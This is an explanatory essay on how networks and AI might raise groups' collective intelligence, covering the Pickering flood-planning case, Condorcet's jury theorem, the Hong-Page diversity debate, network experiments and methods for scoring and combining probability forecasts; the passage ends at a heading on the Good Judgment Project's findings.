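# Collective human intelligence amplified by networks and AI: how groups can decide better, and whether that should come before AGI

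## What does it mean to amplify a group's intelligence?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems or judge questions. It is measured by how well the group does, regardless of how well its members would have done separately. Juries, cabinets, markets and scientific fields all have some of it. When networks, software or AI systems increase this ability, it is called augmented collective intelligence. Proposals for increasing it range from websites that average people's forecasts to the suggestion that well-connected groups of people and machines could do the work that AI companies expect of a single, very capable system.

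### A flood plan for Pickering

Pickering is a small town at the foot of the moors in North Yorkshire, on a stream called Pickering Beck. In August 2001 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, asked the district council for permission to build flood defences along the beck. According to the Ryedale Flood Research Group's *Making Space for People* (2008), residents objected that the defences would put some properties at higher risk and spoil the look of the town, and that the Agency had consulted too little. The Agency withdrew the scheme and hired consultants, who in 2003 set out eight options, from doing nothing to building a tunnel that would carry flood water into a neighbouring stream. No new defences had been built when the town flooded badly in June 2007.

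That September eight residents began to meet university researchers on Tuesday evenings in the town's Memorial Hall. A group like this has three jobs, and the first is to gather information scattered among many people. Residents brought photographs, press cuttings and pieces of flood-damaged carpet. They used their local knowledge to correct the Agency's computer-generated flood maps. One member explained which tributary carried most of the water and which hardly mattered. Such knowledge was important because earlier studies had rejected storing water upstream after modelling one large, reservoir-like structure on a tributary that contributed little to Pickering's floods.

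Then the group had to weigh what it had gathered. One of the researchers wrote a computer model that let members place small dams, called bunds, anywhere on the streams above the town and change their height. It showed how the bunds would affect flooding in a storm like that of June 2007, along with a rough estimate of the cost. The group also looked for faults in its own results. A bund might fail, a delayed flood peak might arrive together with the peak from another river, and farmers would want compensation.

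The remaining job was to settle on an action that people would accept, and the group only partly succeeded. Most members came to think that upstream storage could reduce the risk fairly cheaply, though doubts about its feasibility remained, and all agreed that the authorities should look into it further. The group had no power to build anything, but Ryedale District Council later agreed to spend £800,000 on two embankments, as Durham University reported on the project's news page. A wider partnership also took up the approach, and Forest Research lists representatives of the research group and of other residents' bodies among the partnership's community advisers. Conventional defences had been unaffordable, according to the Environment Agency's *Slowing the flow* (2015).

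The partners built a large flood storage area, two timber bunds and several hundred small dams of wood or heather, and planted 44 hectares of woodland. Forest Research's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* gives the project's own estimate that this work cut the town's chance of flooding in any year from 25% to under 4%. When Pickering stayed largely dry at Christmas 2015, some people credited the scheme and others pointed out that less rain had fallen there than elsewhere. A follow-up study by the partners concluded that the measures had cut the flood peak by 15 to 20% and kept water out of a few homes and the museum.

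It is harder to say how much credit the Tuesday meetings deserve. The Agency's 2007 catchment plan had also recommended looking into water storage, and nobody can rerun the decision without the residents. The example is useful mainly because the three jobs are easy to tell apart.

### Fact and preference, aggregation and deliberation

How far a row of bunds would lower the peak of a flood like the one in 2007 is a question of fact. It had an answer that nobody knew in 2008, and later floods would give some idea of who had been closest to it. Whether a farmer upstream should put up with water on his fields to keep shops in the town dry is a question of preference, so later floods can't settle it.

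Most real decisions involve both facts and values. For example, the Ryedale Flood Research Group concluded that cutting back river maintenance in rural areas might benefit the many people downstream while raising the risk for the few who lived upstream. The size of each effect is a factual question, but whether the trade-off is fair is a question of values. A group that fails to separate the two can end up arguing about a model when its members actually disagree about who should bear the risk.

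What "smarter" can mean also depends on this distinction. On a question of fact, a group improves when its answers get closer to the truth. A question of preference has no outcome to check the answer against, so it makes more sense to ask how many people can live with the result and whether those who lose by it had a proper say. A more accurate answer may not be more widely accepted. The defences of 2001 might have worked exactly as their engineers intended, and the objections about the look of the town and the lack of consultation would still have stood.

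Groups also have two ways of getting from many views to one. Aggregation combines separate judgements by a rule, without requiring members to talk to each other. If the eight residents had each written down the chance of a flood next winter and someone had averaged their estimates, that would have been aggregation. An election aggregates preferences. Deliberation is the exchange of reasons among members before the group judges or decides. The remark about the tributaries was part of deliberation because it gave the group a reason to change the model, and an average of eight numbers would not have included that reason.

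Deliberation is slow. The Ryedale work took a year with eight residents, whereas a formula can combine a hundred thousand answers in a second. Deliberation also exposes people to pressure from one another. The group's coordinator met every member privately between meetings, partly so that they could say what they thought without the others present.

Scholars disagree on whether "collective intelligence" should cover both pooling independent judgements and interaction within a group. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review of the field, Cui and Yasseri (2024) call the first "wisdom of crowds" and associate collective intelligence with the second, though they concede that the boundary is disputed. The broad usage is more useful for practical systems, since many of these let people form a view alone, then argue, then vote.

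### Engelbart, Nielsen and Malone

The ambition to raise this ability with computers goes back at least to Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, proposed a programme to make people better at approaching complex problems, understanding them and finding solutions. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person working with artefacts, language and methods. A computer was one new artefact in that system, and it would bring little benefit unless the methods and training changed with it.

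Most of Engelbart's report concerns individuals, such as an architect who designs a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" does the calculations. A short passage covers teams, in which several people at linked workstations edit one shared structure of notes and arguments. Its best-known line is fictional dialogue, not a finding, from a part of the report that Engelbart wrote to give readers a feel for the possibilities. A character called Joe says that three people working this way seem more than three times as effective as one such person alone, and perhaps ten times as effective as three people without the computers.

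Engelbart later made the group his main subject. He coined the term "Collective IQ", which the Doug Engelbart Institute describes as a measure of how well people can work together on important challenges. *A Call to Action*, which derives from his 2004 conference talk, describes it as a group's capability to deal with complex, urgent problems. This includes understanding the problems, engaging the people with a stake in them, finding and choosing among solutions, carrying out the chosen one, and adjusting when things go wrong. The description covers all three of Pickering's jobs and adds execution. But it includes no test for scoring a group, so the Institute's claim that there is no known limit to how high a group's Collective IQ can go is hard to check, or even to state precisely.

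The physicist Michael Nielsen first thought of intelligence augmentation as something for individuals. Looking back at the early web in *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence* (2008), he wrote that, contrary to his expectations, progress with individuals had been slow and progress with groups spectacular. He would sooner throw out his calculator than give up Google. His explanation is that people who work together have to put their thoughts into symbols so that others can read them, and software can then process those thoughts too, which it can't do with thoughts people keep to themselves. Google, for instance, extracts information from the links that people place between web pages.

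The mechanism is persuasive, but the evidence is weaker, as Nielsen partly admits. His Google example fits only a broad sense of "collective", because one person at a time uses Google. He also had no controlled experiment, though he wished for one that gave an IQ test to one group with the web and one without. The comparison is also dated. A large language model is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. After further training, it can answer questions and work through problems in ordinary prose. Someone working alone now writes out half-formed thoughts for such a model to work on, and so gets the kind of access that Nielsen thought came from working with other people.

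Thomas Malone, who founded the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, calls such groups "superminds", which he defines as groups of individuals who act together in ways that seem intelligent. The definition excludes very little. In an article published by Singapore Management University, his examples include companies, governments, labour markets and the editors of Wikipedia. His practical advice in *Superminds* (2018) is more specific. He suggests starting with the groups that already do the world's work and adding computers to them, whereas many people imagine computers doing most things by themselves, with "humans in the loop" where machines still need them. The bund model at Pickering was a modest example of Malone's approach.

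Malone expected such mixed groups to become useful long before artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. People would supply the general intelligence and machines the specialised skills. That division of labour made sense when the typical example of such a machine was IBM's Watson, a quiz-playing program. How much of it still applies depends on how general the machines have become, and the only way to find out is to score people, machines and mixed groups on the same questions.

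### Scoring a judgement

The standard way to score predictions about factual questions is to have forecasters state probabilities, then check them after the event. One measure is calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain.

Calibration alone is a weak test. Suppose that a town floods in one year out of four. Someone who announces a 25% chance every single year will be perfectly calibrated in the long run and will never give anyone a useful warning. The Brier score catches this. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the questions:

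Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability stated for question i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong scores worse than an uncertain one.

Over four years with one flood, the person who always says 0.25 averages about 0.19. A forecaster who says 0.7 before the flood year and 0.1 before each of the others averages 0.03. (Some studies add a second squared gap, for the event's not happening, which doubles every figure. It is worth checking which version a study uses before comparing numbers.)

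Squaring the error also gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p equals q, and the second is the uncertainty in the event, which the forecaster cannot change. Someone who believes 0.8 and reports 0.8 expects a score of 0.16, while exaggerating to 1.0 raises the expected score to 0.20.

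### Better than whom?

A claim that a method makes a group smarter is incomplete without a standard of comparison. Four common standards, some much harder to beat than others, are the group's average member, its best member, the best AI system working alone, and the institution that now makes the decision.

A hypothetical example shows how much the first three can differ. Five people and an AI system each forecast an event, which then happens.

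| Who forecasts | Probability stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The five members | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 (average 0.11) |
| The members' average forecast | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| The AI system alone | 0.85 | 0.023 |
| All six, with equal weight | 0.725 | 0.076 |

The group's score of 0.09 is better than its average member's 0.11, but averaging guarantees that the group will do at least as well as its average member. The squared error of an average can never be larger than the average of the squared errors, even if everyone in the group is badly wrong. The AI system's score of 0.023 is much better than the group's, and the group's advantage over its average member has no bearing on that difference.

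The last row matters most for understanding hybrid groups, in which people and AI systems both contribute judgements. Adding the machine improved the group, so a comparison of the group with and without AI would correctly show a gain. But the six together still did worse than the machine alone, so anyone who wanted only the most accurate forecast should have used the machine by itself. In the better case, called complementarity, people and AI together beat whichever of the two is better alone. Cui and Yasseri cite research indicating that mixed teams have the potential to do this, but how often they succeed is a separate question.

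A fair comparison between a group and its best member uses the person we could have picked beforehand, based on their record on earlier questions. Every group has a best member in hindsight, but on a single question that person may just have been lucky.

Comparing a group with the existing institution is often what matters most to whoever has to decide, and it is often the hardest comparison to make. A group could do worse than the best AI system and still be a large improvement on the committee that makes the decision today. At Pickering, the existing institution was the Environment Agency and its consultants. The Ryedale Flood Research Group put the cost of its own research at under £110,000, while local newspapers said more than £750,000 had been spent exploring options in and around the town. The two sums paid for different work, so the comparison is only suggestive. Institutions also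 provide things that accuracy scores don't measure, such as legal authority and someone to hold responsible if the bund fails.

### Instead of AGI, before it, or alongside it

Supporters of augmented collective intelligence make three claims about its relation to AGI. The first is that it could be a substitute for AGI, because networks of people and more limited machines would deliver most of what people want from AGI, perhaps even what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. The second is that societies should strengthen their collective judgement before anyone builds AGI, so that they handle its arrival better. The third and most modest is that the two should develop together, with each new generation of AI used to improve how groups reason and decide.

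These claims need different evidence. To replace AGI, groups would have to compete with the best AI system working alone, including systems that do not exist yet. The argument for developing collective intelligence before AGI depends on whether groups can outdo the institutions that now make decisions about AI, and do so in time. Developing the two together makes sense for questions of fact only while people still add something to what AI can do alone. On questions of preference, people have a claim to take part even if they do not make the answers more accurate.

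## When does a group judge better than its members?

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how the number of voters affects the chance that a majority is right. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those conditions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right answer than a smaller one, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

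If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With 11 such voters the chance is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%, because more voters have to be wrong at once to outvote those who are right.

If the same voters are each right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. On such questions a smaller group is more likely to be right than a larger one. Centola reports in a 2022 review, *The network science of collective intelligence*, that in medicine a quorum rule, which lets a large enough minority decide, can beat both the majority of clinicians and the most accurate single clinician.

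A group can also judge worse than its best member when ability is unequal. If one doctor is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among the three is right about 79% of the time. The patient would do better to ask the first doctor alone, provided someone knows which doctor that is.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but their mistakes can still have common causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so if one juror believes a lying witness, others probably do too. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and people in many jobs now consult the same AI systems.

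Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call voter independence "notoriously violated", proved a theorem for a more realistic case, in which voters share evidence that is more often helpful than misleading. Larger groups still do better than small ones, but their chance of being right levels off at roughly the share of cases in which the evidence points to the right answer. If it misleads most people in one case out of ten, a million voters will be right about 90% of the time, and adding another million will not improve that.

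### Errors that cancel

Many judgements are numbers, and the usual way to combine them is to average them. The classic example is Francis Galton's study of a contest at a county fair, where some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. According to Centola, their average came within 1% of the true figure. Overestimates and underestimates had largely cancelled out.

The social scientist Scott Page gave this cancelling a precise form, the diversity prediction theorem. Write xᵢ for each of N estimates, c for their average and θ for the true value:

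(c − θ)² = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² − (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates, which measures how much the members differ. Suppose three people estimate a quantity at 60, 90 and 150, and the true value is 110. Their individual errors are 50, 20 and 40, so the average squared error is (2,500 + 400 + 1,600)/3 = 1,500. Their estimates lie 40, 10 and 50 away from their average of 100, so the variance is (1,600 + 100 + 2,500)/3 = 1,400. The crowd's estimate is that average, which is off by 10, so its squared error is 100, equal to 1,500 − 1,400.

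For any set of estimates, each member's error is the gap between their estimate and the group's average plus the gap between that average and the truth. When we square this sum and average over the members, the cross term vanishes because the gaps around an average add up to zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates. Since variance is never negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average member's.

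Under the theorem, a crowd can become less accurate as its members disagree more. If the person who said 150 had said 240, the variance would have risen from 1,400 to 6,200, but the members' average squared error would have risen more, from 1,500 to 6,600. The crowd's squared error would therefore have risen from 100 to 400. Diversity helps when it comes from people who are about as accurate as the rest and wrong in different directions.

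### How many judges is a hundred judges?

People who read the same newspaper tend to be wrong in the same direction. The effect on an average is easy to calculate if every judge's error varies by the same amount and every pair of judges has the same correlation r. With independent judges, the variance of the average error is the variance of one judge's error divided by n. Correlation multiplies that result by 1 + (n − 1)r. A group of n correlated judges is therefore worth only this many independent ones:

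effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 judges and r = 0.2, the formula gives 100/20.8, or about 5. Ten judges with the same correlation are already worth 3.6, and no number of further judges can take the total above 1/r, which here is exactly 5. Halving the correlation to 0.1 does much more, since the same 100 judges are then worth about 9. So an organiser who already has ten well-informed people should usually look for someone with a different source of information, and not for another ninety who share the existing ones. (Even this is optimistic if everyone shares a constant bias, such as always underestimating costs. Averaging does nothing to reduce that.)

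### Does diversity beat ability?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that a team picked at random from a large pool of able problem-solvers does better than a team of the pool's best performers. Their main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019).

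The problem in the simulation is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100. Higher points are better solutions. A problem-solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, for instance 4, 12 and 5. It checks the point 4 places ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then does the same with 12 and 5, and repeats the list until no step leads to a higher point. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can find a higher point.

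Grim and colleagues found that teams of nine random members reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for the nine best individual performers, and won on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. The best performers lost because they were too similar. On one landscape, all nine had both 4 and 12 on their lists, so when one got stuck, the others usually had little new to try.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the result. Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, sharply criticized the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) and gave a counterexample to it as stated. In her example, two solutions are equally good, and three problem-solvers who satisfy all the assumptions do no better together than the best of them does alone. Ruling out ties between solutions repairs the theorem, but Thompson argued that the repaired version is trivial.

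A pool of six problem-solvers illustrates her argument. The theorem's assumptions imply that all six together always find the best solution, that none of them always finds it alone, and that several copies of one problem-solver achieve no more than a single copy. A team of fifty drawn at random from this pool, with repeats allowed, will almost certainly contain all six. If 10,000 are drawn instead and the best fifty are kept, that team will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same problem-solver. The random team therefore does better, but no employer has to choose between a team of six different people and a team of fifty identical ones.

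Thompson also denied that diversity explained the simulation's result. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they scored below the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which often improves algorithms.

Daniel Kuehn's reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), dismissed her mathematical criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but saw considerable value in her discussion of randomness. Grim and colleagues had a better answer on randomness. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares two lists position by position, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams, without using chance, to cover as many different step lengths as possible, and these teams clearly beat the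 random ones. Daniel Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* also defended diversity as the explanation.

The triviality charge still counts against using the theorem as a guide to hiring, but the simulation doesn't depend on the theorem. The simulation's weakness is that its heights are random, so success on one landscape doesn't predict success on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" performers are really the luckiest. When they smoothed the landscapes so that neighbouring points had similar heights, skill began to carry over from one problem to another, as we expect of experts. On all but the roughest of these landscapes, the team of top performers won by a small margin. When they then allowed a wider range of step lengths, the random teams again outperformed the top performers.

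Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski also replicated the models, and in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* they concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. That seems right, and it should make us wary of using the models to support broader claims. The political theorist Hélène Landemore drew on Hong and Page to argue that including everyone in a decision makes a good answer more likely. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that the theorems she relies on all assume a certain level of ability. Still, the strongest team need not consist of the strongest individuals, because a second person with the same methods adds little.

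### When members see each other's answers

Members of a real group usually talk, which makes their judgments more alike. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked students factual questions, had them answer several times, and let some of them see what others had answered. The answers drew closer together and the students became more confident. Reviewers disagree on what happened to accuracy. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that social influence raises a crowd's error. Centola points to a reanalysis in which the crowd's average did not change significantly and the individual estimates became more accurate. On either reading, the students became more confident even though their collective answer had not improved.

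The diversity prediction theorem shows why convergence need not hurt. Contact reduces the variance, which is bad for the crowd, but it can also reduce the members' errors, which is good. The result depends on which falls more. The three people from the earlier example, with a true value of 110, can illustrate both possibilities:

| What happens | Estimates | Members' average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
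|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 60, 90, 150 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 100 |
| All see all answers, and the least accurate move most | 85, 92, 135 | 525 | 489 | 36 |
| The other two move halfway towards the one who said 90 | 75, 90, 120 | 575 | 350 | 225 |

In the last row, the other two people followed the most accurate member of the group, and both improved their own estimates. Surprisingly, the crowd's average still got worse, moving from 100 to 95, because the person they followed had guessed below the average and pulled it away from the true value.

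Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) compared decentralised and centralised networks in experiments with real groups. In a decentralised network everyone has about the same number of contacts, while in a centralised one most contacts belong to one person or a few. Centola's review reports that decentralised networks made the group's average answer more accurate than the average in control groups whose members had no contact. People who were more accurate to begin with tended to revise their answers less, so the others moved towards them. Centralised networks made the average better or worse depending on whether the person at the centre pulled it towards the truth or away from it. They were more likely to make it worse, because most people err in the same direction as their group.

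Centola's review covers a good deal of his own work, which is a reason to discount its confident tone somewhat. Centola also reports that groups needed more than about 30 members for the improvement to show reliably, and that what works for estimates can fail for yes-or-no choices.

In an invented example, three engineers must decide whether to raise a flood wall that is 105 cm high, and the next flood will reach 110 cm. They estimate its peak at 20, 106 and 107 cm, so two of the three would correctly vote to raise the wall. After discussing their estimates, they revise them to 70, 98 and 98 cm. Their average has improved from about 78 to about 89 cm, but all three now wrongly vote against raising the wall.

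Centralisation looks better when people can tell who is reliable. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) let participants see how accurate others' guesses had been and choose whom to follow. In Centola's account, groups improved as their networks centred on the more accurate people. Hemmatian and colleagues instead conclude from the same study that networks can do best when members explore alone first and connect gradually. Both readings favour networks that change as evidence comes in, but Centola adds that when people have to decide now, they often don't yet know who is accurate.

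### Why no single network is best

Unlike a group estimating a number, a group searching for a solution, such as a drug design or a piece of software, can test each proposal and see how well it works. Members can therefore safely copy the best proposal so far, as long as they don't do so too soon.

Researchers picture such a search as a walk over a landscape, as in Hong and Page's simulation. An easy problem has one smooth hill, so any step upwards leads towards the top. A hard problem has many peaks, and a group that climbs the first decent one may never find the highest. Winter Mason and colleagues (2008) studied groups on both kinds of problem, and Hemmatian and colleagues' summary reports that densely connected groups did best on the easy kind because good solutions spread quickly. Sparser networks did better on the hard kind, such as a lattice, in which each person sees only a few neighbours.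 Fairly good solutions spread slowly there, which gives people elsewhere time to develop better ones.

Later evidence is mixed. Centola describes an experiment in which hundreds of trials on an online labour platform gave inconsistent results. He blames the unrepresentative participants and a game design that let them see how popular each solution was across the whole group. In another experiment, data scientists competed in teams on complex problems. Half the teams with sparse networks found the best possible solution and none of the fully connected teams did, but there were only eight competitions.

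These findings imply that no one network design is best for every task. A network with one hub spreads a good solution quickly when everyone can see that it is good, but it spreads the hub's errors when nobody can tell. Connecting everyone to everyone works well for estimates and simple problems, but it makes groups agree too early on hard ones. As a compromise, Centola prefers a decentralised network with few connections per person, which should handle both estimates and hard problems but would be slower on easy ones.

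A group's performance depends on its members' habits as much as on how they are connected. Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic (2016) found, in Hemmatian and colleagues' summary, that groups do best when the effects of the two offset each other. For example, a dense network suits people who follow the majority better than people who instantly copy the top performer. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, used simulations to test who should be connected to whom. Connecting people with different abilities worked best throughout. But connecting people with similar knowledge worked better in the long run, because it kept the network as a whole diverse.

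An organisation that doesn't know which kind of problem it faces can collect independent answers first and hold the discussion afterwards, which preserves a record of what people thought before they influenced each other. Discussion has drawbacks, including a tendency to leave out what only one member knows, but without it the members don't learn from each other.

### Is there a general group intelligence?

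So far, how well a group does has depended on the task. But some groups might be better than others at most tasks, just as people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise that pattern in individuals as a general factor of intelligence. Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris, Thomas Malone and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups.

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people in groups of two to five tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgements and negotiation. One factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in the groups' scores and helped predict how well they did on a further, more complex task. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its most intelligent member.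 Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, when they took turns in conversation more equally, and when they included more women. Woolley and colleagues attributed this last link largely to women's higher scores on the eyes test.

Critics doubted both the factor and its independence from individual ability. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from the original work and later studies. They argued that a single factor explained little of the performance on many tasks, and that one could seem to exist because a few groups made little effort on everything. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three new studies and found that members' own IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups, nearly the opposite of what the 2010 paper had concluded.

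Woolley and colleagues disputed the reanalysis. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), a larger response by Christoph Riedl and colleagues, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How well a group worked together, such as how it coordinated effort and used its members' skills, predicted that factor better than the members' individual skill did. The larger sample addresses the concern about small samples, but Woolley and Malone co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent replication.

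Some groups are probably consistently better than others across short laboratory tasks. Researchers still dispute how much of this comes from cooperation and how much from having clever members. Even a well-established general factor in group performance would not show that a high-scoring group beats its own best member, because it only compares groups with each other.

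## How can many forecasts be combined into one?

A prediction poll asks people for probabilities, scores those forecasts as the outcomes become known, and combines them with a formula. The best-documented polls are those of the Good Judgment Project, a team based largely at the University of Pennsylvania. It competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015.

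One early question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Forecasters gave a probability and could change it until the question closed. As Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Crowd prediction systems*, the project's software then combined these forecasts into one. In the final season it kept roughly the most recent fifth of the forecasts from ordinary teams and discarded the rest as stale. It gave more weight to people with good records, and the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. Then it took the weighted average and moved it further from 50%. The project chose these settings using data from earlier seasons, before anyone knew the answers to the new questions.

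### Why honesty pays

A combined forecast is only useful if people report what they believe. The Brier score gives them a reason to, because the expected score given earlier is lowest for an honest forecast. It comes from weighting the two possible outcomes by the forecaster's belief q, where p is the stated probability:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome rather than the square of that gap, someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

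An organiser can also make a proper rule improper by the way they apply it. The tournament averaged each question's daily scores over the days it stayed open, and many questions closed as soon as the event happened. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) considers an event with a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. If the event happens, only the early forecasts count, but if it doesn't, the early error is averaged with a perfect second half. Someone who honestly says 60% at the start therefore expects a score of about 0.17, but can expect a better score of 0.15 by exaggerating to 75%.

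### Mean, median or odds?

The simplest ways to combine probabilities are to take their mean or median. A third way is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With three forecasts, we multiply the odds, take the cube root and convert the result back to a probability.

| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
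|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70%, 80% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| 60%, 70%, 99% | 76% | 70% | 88% |
| 60%, 70%, 99.99% | 77% | 70% | 97% |

The median ignores how sure the third person is. That helps if she mistyped her answer, but it loses useful information if she has seen the minister's resignation letter. The mean barely changes if her forecast rises from 99% to 99.99%, although the odds increase about a hundredfold. The geometric mean of the odds reflects that difference, so one reckless forecaster can dominate it, and a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% overrides everyone else.

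Whether to average probabilities or log odds depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the same claim at 1% and 10%. If one of them has the right probability and we have no idea which, the answer is the mean, 5.5%, whereas averaging log odds gives 3.2%. More often, each expert has part of the evidence and neither has the right probability. Averaging log odds suits that case better, because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds.

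The choice made almost no difference in the tournament's last season. With weighting and the other adjustments in place, the best forecasters' polls scored 0.156 when Atanasov and colleagues averaged probabilities and 0.157 when they averaged the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to the geometric mean. (The project used the doubled version of the Brier score, on which a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0.5.)

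The plain mean also has theoretical support. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) proved in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* that it does substantially better than a randomly chosen expert, provided that each additional expert's information adds less than the one before. The guarantee improves if the person combining the forecasts also knows how likely the event seemed before any expert spoke, and moves the average away from that estimate.

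### Three people who say 70%

Suppose that three forecasters each say 70%. Every method in the table would return 70%. But if each has a different reason for expecting the event, someone who knew all three reasons should be more confident than any of them. Extremising allows for this by pushing the combined forecast p away from 50%, usually with this formula:

extremised forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

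This raises the odds to the power a. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so when a is 2 the odds become 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84%.

The right power, a, depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If they all read the same article, a should be 1 and the answer should stay at 70%. If their evidence is entirely separate, and the event had a 50% chance before any evidence, a should be 3 and the answer is about 93%. In a simple model where each forecaster sees one signal with normally distributed noise, the right power equals the effective number of judges described earlier. Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 count as two independent ones, so a should be 2.

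In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Baron, Mellers and colleagues add that random error pulls averages too close to 50%. If the evidence supports 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but as many as 90 points too low, so errors tend to lower the mean. This should not affect the median, and Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that extremising improved the median as well. They concluded that forecasters sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50% because they know they are missing information, and that the group as a whole is missing less.

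### When extremising misleads

Members of a close team have already shared much of their evidence, so extremising can count it twice. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) notes that the average forecast of the project's elite teams often needed little or no adjustment. In the last season the project used a power of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones. Overconfident groups need their forecasts made less extreme, and Baron and colleagues found cases where the best power was below 1.

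Using 50% as the neutral point can push a forecast the wrong way. Suppose a town floods in one year out of ten, and several forecasters with different information each put this year's chance at 30%. Each has found reason to think a flood is more likely than usual, but squaring the odds lowers the combined forecast to about 16%. Each forecaster's evidence has raised the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.9. Applying that factor twice to the original odds gives a forecast of about 62%.

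*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends measuring how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate, the frequency of such events. Its method made the average forecast less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. This happened more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it.

Confidence also makes the error larger when something unforeseen happens. In September 2011 the project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best forecasters began at roughly 20% and then went lower over the following weeks. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.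 Squaring the odds would have turned the initial 20% into 6%.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises a different worry, that analysts can choose the power freely. Choosing it after seeing the outcomes can make the method look better than it is, so it matters that the project routinely fitted the power on earlier seasons.

### What the Good Judgment Project found

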